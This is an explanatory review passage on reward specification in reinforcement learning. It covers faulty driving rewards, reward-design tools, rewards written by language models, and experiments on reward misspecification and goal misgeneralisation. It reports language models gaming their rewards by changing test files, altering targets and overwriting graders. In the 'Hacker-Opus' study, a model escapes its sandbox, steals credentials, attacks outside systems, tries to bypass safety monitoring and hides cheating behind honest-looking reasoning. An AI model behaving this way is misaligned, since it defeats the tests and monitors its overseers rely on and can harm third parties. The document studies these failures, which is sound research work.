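Some faults in a reward can be found without training a system on it. Suppose one car drives well for half its journey and then crashes, while another stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues calculated the total reward each car would get under the published rewards. Nine of the ten papers they studied closely gave enough information for this calculation, and in seven of those nine, the car that crashed got the higher total.

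This happens because rewards for progress add up before the crash. In Knox's illustration, a car gains 1 point for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 point for crashing, so it ends with 3 points, while the parked car has 0. His slides also list a reward published in 2019 that gives (v − 40)/40 points per step, where v is a speed between 40 and 80 kilometres an hour, and deducts 10 points for a collision. At 80 kilometres an hour, the car gains 1 point per step, so ten steps offset the deduction for a collision.

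A reward can rank these two drives correctly and still accept far too many crashes. Suppose a safe arrival earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Let p be the probability that a trip ends safely. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

0 = p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−50)

which gives p = 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten earns 4 points on average, so training would prefer it to a parked one.

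To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted p into a distance. At the point of indifference there are p/(1 − p) safe trips for every crash, and the crash happens halfway through a trip, so

kilometres per crash = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × length of a trip

For trips of 10 kilometres, the example gives 5.5 × 10 = 55 kilometres per crash.

None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the most cautious of them, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver would have scored as well as a parked car. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but a gap of 2,000 times leaves room for a lot of error. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

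The obvious fix is a larger penalty. To require a million kilometres between crashes on 10-kilometre trips, a designer who gives 10 points for arriving would have to deduct about a million for crashing. A car still learning to drive crashes often, so it might correctly learn from this penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection and suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the car improves. With either method, the designer can base the final penalty on how many crashes people would accept, rather than on what works early in training.

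### Rewards fitted to one learner

A reward given only for success is hard to learn from, so experts often replace it with one that gives more frequent feedback. They usually tune the replacement while training with a single algorithm. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked whether the tuned reward works well only with that algorithm.

The study used a small game called Hungry-Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can't eat while it is thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Success is the number of steps it spends without hunger. The designer assigns points to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

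Booth and colleagues found that the reward that gave the best results with one algorithm and group of settings could do worse than others when the algorithm or settings changed. Experts who designed rewards for the game by trial and error overfitted them to the algorithm they were using. This makes published comparisons of algorithms less reliable, because the algorithm used to tune the reward has an advantage. Knox and colleagues suspect a similar problem with the length of training, because designers typically test many rewards in short runs and then use the chosen one in a much longer run.

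The experts also mistakenly judged each state by itself, although the learner maximises a total. For example, a designer might give 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.8 for being only hungry, and 0 for being thirsty. Each number looks sensible, since the best state earns the most and thirst prevents eating. But if the food and water are in opposite corners, six steps apart, an agent that eats until it gets thirsty has about ten good steps, then spends seven steps walking to the water and drinking, and six walking back hungry. That is 14.8 points in 23 steps, or 0.64 per step, and less if it gets thirsty again on the way back. An agent that stays beside the water and never eats earns more than 0.7 per step, so the best policy under this reward is to go hungry for the whole game.

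### Helping people find the faults

Designers who work by trial and error find only the faults their tests expose, so choosing better tests should help. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) built a program that chooses the next test for the designer. The program uses the model from inverse reward design to keep a set of candidate purposes that fit the rewards the designer has written so far. It then looks for a situation where the designer's next revision should narrow down the candidates most.

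Their task was a simplified driving problem in which a car has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six quantities, including speed, steering effort and closeness to other cars. They compared the situations the program proposed with random ones and with the most crowded ones, where obstacles were nearest to the car. With simulated designers, whose true purpose was known, the program's choices led to significantly better rewards than either. Crowded roads were often less useful than they looked, and in one case a nearly empty road with two other cars was enough to make the car crash.

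He and Dragan then ran the comparison with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. After ten minutes of practice, the experts revised rewards over four rounds under each of the three ways of choosing situations, producing 36 designs. Nobody knew the experts' true purposes, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as those against colliding, leaving the road or stopping. Rewards revised with the program's proposals led to the fewest violations on average in situations held back for testing.

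All the experts received new situations to test, so the study compares ways of choosing those situations and doesn't show how much better the program is than a designer working alone. The rules also missed some bad driving, such as tailgating. The program can propose only situations that its simulator can generate, so tests in a driving simulator without pedestrians would never reveal that the reward ignores them.

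Another approach is to give the designer a number that summarises how well a reward agrees with people's preferences. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks some attempts, or gambles between attempts, and the reward ranks the same ones by their expected totals. Let P be the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. Let X be the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y the number tied only in the person's ranking. Then

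coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

Kendall's rank correlation coefficient is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they disagree completely. For example, a driving reward might give 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of arriving and a 10 percent chance of crashing is then worth 4 on average. The order by expected reward is arrival, gamble, parked car, crash. A cautious person would put the parked car above the gamble. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

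Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with reinforcement learning experience, using the Hungry-Thirsty game. Each participant saw 12 attempts at the game, ranked by the game's own measure of success but presented as ranked by a domain expert. They then chose between pairs of rewards, seeing either the rewards alone, the rewards with their coefficients, or the rewards with their coefficients and a chart of the rankings. A choice counted as correct if the chosen reward trained better agents, averaged over three algorithms and several settings.

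| Information given | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, coefficient and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, more than half of the participants did no better than guessing, although three chose correctly every time. Participants also took less time on average with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant and does not account for the time a real expert would need to rank the attempts.

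These people chose between existing rewards, which is easier than writing one. The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight, regardless of the stakes. Twelve attempts make 66 pairs, and a reward that orders one of them wrongly scores 0.97, even if its mistake is to rank a crash above a parked car. The coefficient is a good way to compare two rewards, but a designer still has to check which pairs are wrong.

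### Letting a program write the reward

Trial and error takes a lot of work, and language models can now do much of it. *Iterative reward design* is a loop in which a model proposes some rewards as computer code, a learner trains on each of them, and the program evaluates the trained policies and sends the results back to the model for a revision. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes the aim of the loop with a formula from earlier work:

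R* = the reward R that maximises E[F(A(R))]

Here A(R) is the policy that learning algorithm A produces when trained on reward R, and F is the designer's score for that policy. Because the formula includes the algorithm, the best reward for one algorithm may not be the best for another. The overfitting that Booth and colleagues observed results directly from solving this problem for one algorithm and then switching to another.

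In Eureka, a system that Ma and colleagues published in 2024, a language model writes rewards and revises them using training results. In one run, the task was to make a robot arm press a button. Eureka gave the model the task description and the simulator's code, and the model wrote eight rewards, each the sum of parts such as reaching for the button and pressing it. Eureka then trained a policy on each reward for a million steps. The policies' success rates ranged from 0 to 89 percent. Eureka kept the best reward, showed the model how the value of each part had changed during training, and prompted it for an improved version.

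Researchers have since proposed many variations, usually testing each on different tasks with different models. The 2026 paper introduces a benchmark called BIRD and uses it to compare six published methods under the same conditions. The 21 tasks use simulated robots and include walking, moving objects and helping patients. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 policies in each search, while the sixth, designed to use less compute, trained four.

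A method called REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines members of each, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. None of the others was consistently ahead of the rest. The researchers also tested 30 separate design choices, on nine tasks and with up to three of the methods, and only four clearly helped:

- They gave the model a history of the last four turns.
- They summarised the feedback before the model read it.
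- They judged each reward by whether its policy completed the task.
- They evaluated each policy at the point in training where it scored highest under its own reward.

Several of the ideas that didn't help were the researchers' own. They then added a few simple choices to one of the existing methods, trying 24 combinations on four tasks. The resulting method beat all but one of the six published methods, and a variant that ranked rewards by the benchmark's own signal beat all six. Both kept their lead when the researchers left out the tasks used for development.

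With a fixed budget of 16 rewards, Eureka did about equally well on seven of ten tasks whether it wrote all 16 at once or revised them over many rounds. On three harder tasks, writing them all at once gave the worst results. Later rounds mostly changed the weights of existing terms, as the driving researchers had done by hand.

The revised rewards also didn't become more like the *reference reward*, which comes with each task and is hidden from the model. The researchers measured the distance between the two in 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one combination and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the reference didn't reliably score better either. Success in this loop is therefore evidence that a reward trains one learner well, but only weak evidence that it expresses the same goal as the reference.

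Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested whether a language model writes a better reward when the purpose is explained in detail. They used simulated problems of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic, and measured how well each reward agreed with a target reward using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. One version of the prompt named only the task and what the system could observe. Another added a very detailed description of the aim, written by a model that had read the target reward's code.

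The description helped with some aims. It raised the coefficient from 0.67 to 1.00 when the target was simply to maximise average traffic speed. But when the target traded speed against safe distances, the coefficient was only 0.17 with the detailed description. For an insulin target that put the patient's health first, the coefficient was 0.16 without a description and 0.21 with one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then had a language model use the same descriptions to pick the better outcome in many imagined pairs, and a separate program calculated weights that fitted its choices. This raised the insulin result to 0.84, though the traffic trade-off reached only 0.20. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the experiment doesn't show how people would do, because a language model made the choices. But in the insulin case, the description contained enough information to rank outcomes,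 and the model that wrote the reward directly failed to turn that information into suitable weights.

### High scores and strange gaits

An automated search can only be as good as the score it uses to judge policies. To check whether high scores on BIRD meant good behaviour, two of the paper's authors watched 257 video clips of trained robots and rated how fully each robot completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked. They did not know which method had produced the behaviour.

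On the simple robot-arm tasks, the raters' judgments of completion closely followed the benchmark's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.36 for robots helping patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots that had to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing their limbs as they moved.

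Reinforcement learning often finds odd ways of moving, so the problem might have come from the search rather than the reference reward. To check, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand. One hopped facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained robots. The reward for walking combines upright posture, forward speed and low effort, and a robot can evidently score well on it without walking. Methods that rank policies by this reward will keep the ones that exploit it best.

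The ratings came from only two people, both of whom helped to write the paper, and they agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). Their opinion of the humanoids is harder to dismiss, because they gave the lowest possible score in 70 of 73 ratings and were highly confident in every one. Strange movement was much less common outside the humanoid clips. Across all the tasks, 11 of the 75 clips with high ratings for completion looked unnatural.

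Whether an unnatural gait is a failure depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants a parcel moved across a warehouse may not mind a robot that hops backwards. A policy that learned to scratch a patient's itch is harder to excuse. It scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A person watching the video could easily miss this, since force is invisible.

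Some methods replace the benchmark's score with the judgement of a model that looks at images from the video. BIRD again used Claude Opus 5 for this. It was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies, but its error on the best ones was almost twice as large, so such a judge becomes less useful as the policies improve. Some camera angles also hid the result from the judge, which gave a score anyway. The researchers noticed this only when they looked at the clips themselves.

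### How far this applies to language models

These studies are good evidence that skilled people tune rewards by watching results and make recognisable mistakes in the process. The studies can't show how often developers of language models make the same mistakes. The samples are small and mostly academic, and the papers on driving are several years old.

A robotics researcher typically writes a handful of weighted terms and can train 40 policies to compare them. Rewards for language models more often come from human comparisons, automatic tests or another model with a rubric, so there may be no list of weights to adjust. Knox argues that what developers learn from human comparisons isn't a reward function in the usual sense. A full training run for a large model also costs too much to repeat dozens of times. Developers who tune a reward on small models and then use it on a large one run the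 risk Booth and colleagues found, that the reward suits only the learner it was tuned on.

The comparison of a crash, a parked car and a safe arrival needs no training runs, and it works for any grader that produces a number. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for finishing a job, and 0 either for stopping to ask the user or for failing and wrecking the user's files. The agent then does best by going ahead whenever it has any chance of finishing, however likely the damage. With a penalty of 9 for wrecked files, it should stop unless its chance of finishing is above 90 percent, so it would still go ahead with almost a one in ten risk of wrecking them. Limiting that risk to one in 1,000 requires a penalty of 999 and a grader that can detect the damage.

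## Experiments with faulty rewards

An experimenter can measure exactly how well a learner achieves the intended purpose, hide that measurement from training, and compare it with the reward as the learner improves. Developers can rarely do this. To make the comparison, some researchers deliberately put a specification error in a simple task, while others keep an error they have already found in a task built for ordinary training.

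### Traffic, epidemics and a sudden drop

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately gave learners faulty rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling cars among human drivers, managing a city's response to COVID, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They chose a true reward for each task and wrote a total of nine proxy rewards. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured how well the networks did on the true reward. The largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

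| Task | Error in the proxy | Did larger networks lower the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Health cost given too little weight | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
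| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes, gradually |

The proxy that replaced commute time with average speed shows how a sudden drop happens. Small networks merged their cars from a slip road into the motorway traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and they all travel at 27 metres a second, the average speed is 27. If it waits and the others travel at 30, the average is 28.6, so waiting scores higher on the proxy. But over 3 kilometres, the average journey takes 111 seconds if the car merges. If it is still waiting when the simulation ends after 1,000 seconds, the other 20 cars take 100 seconds each and the average is 143 seconds.

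Pan and colleagues call such a drop a phase transition. The larger network has switched to a different strategy, so extrapolating from the results of smaller networks doesn't predict the drop. Training time also mattered. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Whether two of the five failures should count as failures depends on whose purpose the system is meant to serve. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible illness may cause unrest, but many public health officials would welcome the result. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk more but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more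 overall, even allowing for fewer emergency visits. That is a failure for a patient who has to choose the cheapest treatment, but perhaps not for one with good insurance.

Most of the faulty proxies looked reasonable, because across 30 attempts by the same policy they usually rose and fell with the true reward, even when training on the proxy lowered the true reward. Only the proxy based on average speed had a negative correlation. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies without the true reward, by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from those of a smaller policy that people had checked. Random guessing would rank a bad policy above a good one half the time, and every detector they reported did so less than 60 percent of the time on at least one of the five sets of policies.

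### A cheat has to happen before training can reward it

These networks began with no knowledge of traffic or disease, whereas a language model starts with habits from earlier training, which affect whether it ever tries to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task to find out where the habit of cheating comes from. The model has to combine a few numbers, using each once, to reach a target. One file contains the problem and a space for the answer, and another contains the test. The model returns both files, so it can solve the problem or tamper with either file. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, training rewards only a passing test. An attempt counts as cheating if it passes the test but fails a hidden check that uses the original problem.

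Of eight open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, six got better at the arithmetic and didn't learn to cheat. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up cheating about 60 percent of the time, always by changing the problem. For example, when asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it made 175 and then changed the target to 175.

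The researchers then added supervised fine-tuning, a common preparatory step in which a model learns to imitate written examples. The examples were 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2 percent of them, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. The models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had been honest without the examples, reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent during training. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its cheating rate also stayed near zero, which is good evidence that those few examples caused the cheating.

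A follow-up varied the share of examples that showed cheating, using 2,000 examples each time. Three smaller models began cheating earlier when that share was 20 percent than when it was 5 percent. Two of them also had a higher final rate of cheating at 20 percent, while the third reached about 80 percent in both cases.

In the two models that cheated without the examples, cheating started as the true reward levelled off, which fits Wu and Tang's finding that models relapsed when honest solutions rarely earned the full reward. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheating started as the true reward fell. This timing is less informative than it looks, because a cheating attempt has a true reward of zero by definition. If a model cheats on 90 percent of problems, its true reward can't be above 10 percent. The fall does show that cheating replaced honest solutions the model had been able to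 find.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried to stop the cheating during reinforcement learning. Telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to modify the test stopped it, but a strict version of the instruction reduced the true reward to zero, and a milder one left it near 40 percent. Taking points off detected cheats worked better. Even a small penalty can help, because the algorithm compares attempts at the same problem. If five honest solutions earn 1 and three cheats earn 0.75, the average is about 0.91, so the update makes the cheats less likely. On a problem that no attempt solves honestly, the same cheats still score higher than the failures, so larger penalties should work better, as they did in the experiments.

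*Investigating reward hacking*, by EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, reports how hard it can be to get models to cheat at all. The group created roughly 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of flaw among their graders, and put hints about the flaws in the problem descriptions. It tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for flaws. In one run, the measure of cheating rose a fifth as fast as the reward, and some of the rise in that measure came from honest programs with bugs that the weak graders missed.

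EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to cheat, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of the new exploits. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen did so in fewer than 5 percent.

That difference matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model does in its own attempts. If a model tries a cheat once in 100,000 attempts and training collects 30,000, the cheat will probably never earn a reward. A model also gets more practice with a cheat that works everywhere. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B could cheat on every programming problem by overwriting the function that checked its answers, and it learned to do this in every run, usually within 100 steps. In EleutherAI's problems, a cheat that got past one grader often wouldn't have worked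 on the next.

Models don't always learn to use a cheat they know about. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe experiments at the UK AI Security Institute with GPT-OSS and the open Olmo 3 models. They first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and posts describing three ways to cheat programming tests. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Both GPT-OSS models learned to cheat when the prompt described the methods, even though it also told the models not to use them.

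### From arithmetic to other programs

Khalifa and colleagues tested three of their models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the cheating rate among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 4 percent before any of this training to 41 percent after it. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3 to 38 percent. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3 percent after fine-tuning to 17 percent after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, the final rates were 10 to 14 percent.

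The models also cheated in a new way. One problem asked for the largest number smaller than n that divides n. Both visible tests had the answer 1, so a model wrote a program that always returned 1. The models had learned to tamper with files in the arithmetic task, so they seem to have picked up a more general tendency to aim for passing the tests.

The percentages cover only passing solutions, so they can rise even if the model cheats no more than before. If 10 of 100 passing solutions cheat, and the model later still produces 10 that cheat but only 30 honest ones, the rate rises from 10 to 25 percent. The models were also told in the prompt that they would be rewarded only if the tests passed, so the results don't show how they would behave for a user who asked only for a working program. Another language model judged which solutions were cheating, and its agreement with human judges ranged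 from moderate to substantial.

### Loops and shortcuts on small grids

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted AI Safety Gridworlds so that a language model could read each map as text. AI Safety Gridworlds is a set of nine small environments that DeepMind researchers released in 2017. Several of them have both an observed reward and a hidden score that measures what the designer wants. The prompt described the map and the available moves but not the goal.

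Boat Race is a simplified version of the problem OpenAI had with CoastRunners. The agent earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction round a track, but it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth, with an observed reward of 9 and a hidden score of 13. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps, with an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Stepping back and forth therefore earned less than driving laps, even in observed reward.

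To test whether the models simply didn't know what the task was, the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a version that doesn't reason at length before it acts, that it should complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so stating the goal helped a lot, but 22 was still less than half the score of the version that reasoned at length and had no stated goal. The test covered only one model in one environment, and the prompt included the goal without the reason for it.

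Good scores could also be misleading. In an environment with a square that may switch the agent off, a safe agent makes no effort to avoid being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score because it mistook the square for an object to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended up going back and forth, which earned an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned an observed reward of 24 by completing laps, only slightly more, so training settled on the behaviour the models found first.

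In another environment, a shortcut crosses a hazardous square. The observed reward deducts points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always deducts them. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, arguing that the models were competent enough to find a rewarding route at once and never tried the safe one. This fits Boat Race but can't fully explain the shortcut. When the supervisor is absent, the safe detour earns less reward than the shortcut, so training would discourage the detour even if the model tried it.

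Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. Giving the models a longer history of their own moves didn't help, and neither did assigning reward to individual steps. Training went well when the observed reward matched the purpose, in an environment where lava moved between training and testing. In another environment, the smaller models learned to walk into water because drowning ended the step penalties, much like the walking robot that learned to fall over.

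### Hacker-Opus

In these experiments, the researchers built the flaws themselves or chose tasks known for them. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic instead used flaws that had appeared in the company's own training tasks. They took a checkpoint (a saved version) of a Claude Opus-class model and trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. They called the result Hacker-Opus and compared it with the original checkpoint.

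Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training, and then went much further in simulated security exercises. In one simulation, based on incidents reported by the UK AI Security Institute, it was told that it had real internet access and that nothing outside the exercise was a permitted target. It attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. Another simulation was modelled on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In that one, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials, searched for the answer key and tried to take control of the grader.

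In a third simulation, Hacker-Opus found notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target appeared to be real, then attacked it. The starting checkpoint never made an unauthorised attack.

Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, repeatedly tried to bypass safety monitoring so it could cheat, and gave dangerous advice about weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. Its written reasoning in these cases showed a strong concern with satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

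When no grader was apparent, the model behaved like an ordinary Claude model. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's discussion of the study, it refused to help a user with a terrorist plot or to escape when someone urged it to. The same kinds of requests could succeed if the researchers added a prompt saying that the model would be graded and put a grader in plain view. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task.

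This bears on the dispute over whether reward becomes a learner's goal. Alex Turner had predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't produce reward-seeking unprompted, but this model does harmful things when a grader appears to reward them and refuses when no grader does. That doesn't settle the dispute, because a model can work to satisfy a grader without having the training reward itself as its goal. The model's tampering with its own reward function is harder to explain that way, although these environments had given it unusually good reasons to learn about graders.

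### Would ordinary training do the same?

Anthropic had built the environments for real training, so their flaws were the kind that developers introduce by accident. The mixture was unrealistic, because the researchers chose all 80 environments for being exploitable, while a normal run would also include many sound tasks and some effort to catch cheating. They consider the experiment a plausible picture of a run in which the company had made no significant effort to catch cheating.

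No one can predict from this how much cheating would result from a run with, say, two flawed environments in 80. Countdown-Code shows that a small proportion of bad examples can be enough to lead some models to cheat but have almost no effect on others. However, that paper varied written examples, whereas a flawed environment has no effect until the model finds the flaw, and can then reward the cheat thousands of times.

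The comparison with the starting checkpoint shows that the training changed the model. A third model, trained for as long on repaired versions of the same tasks, would help separate the effect of cheating from that of long reinforcement learning in general. In their smaller study, Golechha and colleagues trained such models with identical settings but the cheats disabled. One of them also drifted slightly towards misaligned behaviour, so the control is worth including.

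Anthropic's researchers tentatively conclude that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent security incidents. That seems about right, since the experiment shows that such training can produce the behaviour in a capable model, but not what caused any particular incident. There is some evidence that ordinary training has this problem too. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says that its audits before release hadn't warned it of misalignment this severe, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour.

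### How far the misbehaviour spreads

Astral Codex Ten contrasts Hacker-Opus with earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on nothing but insecure code. The model started recommending theft as a way to make money and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on over a thousand examples of gaming the criteria for small tasks, such as writing a poem. Although this cheating was harmless, some of the models went on to misbehave in unrelated ways.

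Both experiments trained models to imitate examples. Misbehaviour has spread less consistently when models learned to cheat through rewards. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's 2025 finding that cheating on programming tasks led to broad misalignment. Their models cheated reliably, but broad misalignment appeared inconsistently. After training on the invented documents and then on flawed tasks, the worst Olmo model averaged 12.8 percent misaligned responses across six evaluations. Most of this came from one evaluation, Frame Colleague, where the rate was 65 percent. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised the average before any reinforcement learning, so reading about cheating may account for part of the effect.

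They also found that a KL penalty could make the cheating harder to spot. An Olmo model trained with the penalty learned to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A developer who relied on that reasoning could mistake the model for an honest one. The models that reasoned openly about cheating showed more misalignment elsewhere.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that models that learned to cheat developed almost no other misbehavior. They trained two large open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of flawed programming tasks without telling them about the flaws. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. It also replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success, which the researchers had thought impossible.

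Both models then cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, especially programming tasks and ones where the scoring was easy to guess, though they often gave up after trying one exploit. They did no worse than before on tests of character, sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The researchers also tried to provoke wider misalignment by adding a prompt that called cheating profoundly unsafe. Cheating dipped for a while and then returned, and results on the other tests hardly changed.

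Both models became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on insecure code, so the models aren't simply immune. The researchers suspect that the invented documents in earlier studies taught models to see reward hacking as a character trait that goes with malice. Models that discover cheats for themselves may instead learn a set of useful tricks. They also admit that their training may have been too weak or too narrow to produce more misalignment.

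Astral Codex Ten offers a related explanation, based on the work on insecure code. When the user said the code was for a security class, the model could learn to write it without becoming worse in general. A model that treats beating a grader as part of getting through training may likewise have no reason to see itself as a villain. The blog also reports a suggestion by the writer Nostalgebraist that quick habits, such as a clickbait style, carry over from training more readily than long plans made to reach a goal. The experiments described here did not directly test any of these explanations.

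Hacker-Opus's misbehaviour was the most severe in any of these studies, but it was narrow in that it depended on a grader. That narrowness is less reassuring the more often a model in use thinks something is grading it. A coding agent usually has tests to pass, and a user can mention a score in any prompt. The narrowness also makes the problem easier to miss, since most of the usual behavioural evaluations contain no obvious grader and so gave little indication that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus. Anthropic says it has since added evaluations aimed at this behaviour to its pre-release checks, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution.

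## Experiments on which goal a learner acquires

Hacker-Opus learned to cheat because its training tasks rewarded cheating. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is right, as with the boat that might have learned to head for red buoys. To detect it, an experimenter needs a situation in which the intended and learned goals lead to different behaviour, such as a course with the buoy moved.

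### A coin that was always in the same place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created such a situation in CoinRun, a video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

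The reward was correct on every training level, but an agent that ran to the right collected the same 10 points as one that looked for the coin. Langosco and colleagues think running to the right was easier for the network to learn.

Counting collected coins would have understated this failure. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A program that ignored the screen and picked at random among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50 percent, because many coins lie on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

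Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels, where an agent that ran past it earned nothing. Moving the coin in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results, and moving it more often helped further.

A little variation during training isn't always enough to teach the intended goal. In a maze game, researchers trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner when they moved the cheese elsewhere. They then trained other mice with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and enlarged the region in steps. The mice relied on location until the region was quite large. A mouse that heads for the corner still ends up near the cheese, so the wrong goal probably reduced reward too little for training to remove it.

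In another maze, the reward was a yellow line. When the mouse later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. That was a mistake only if the developers cared about the shape rather than the colour, and nothing in the training distinguished the two.

### Following the wrong guide

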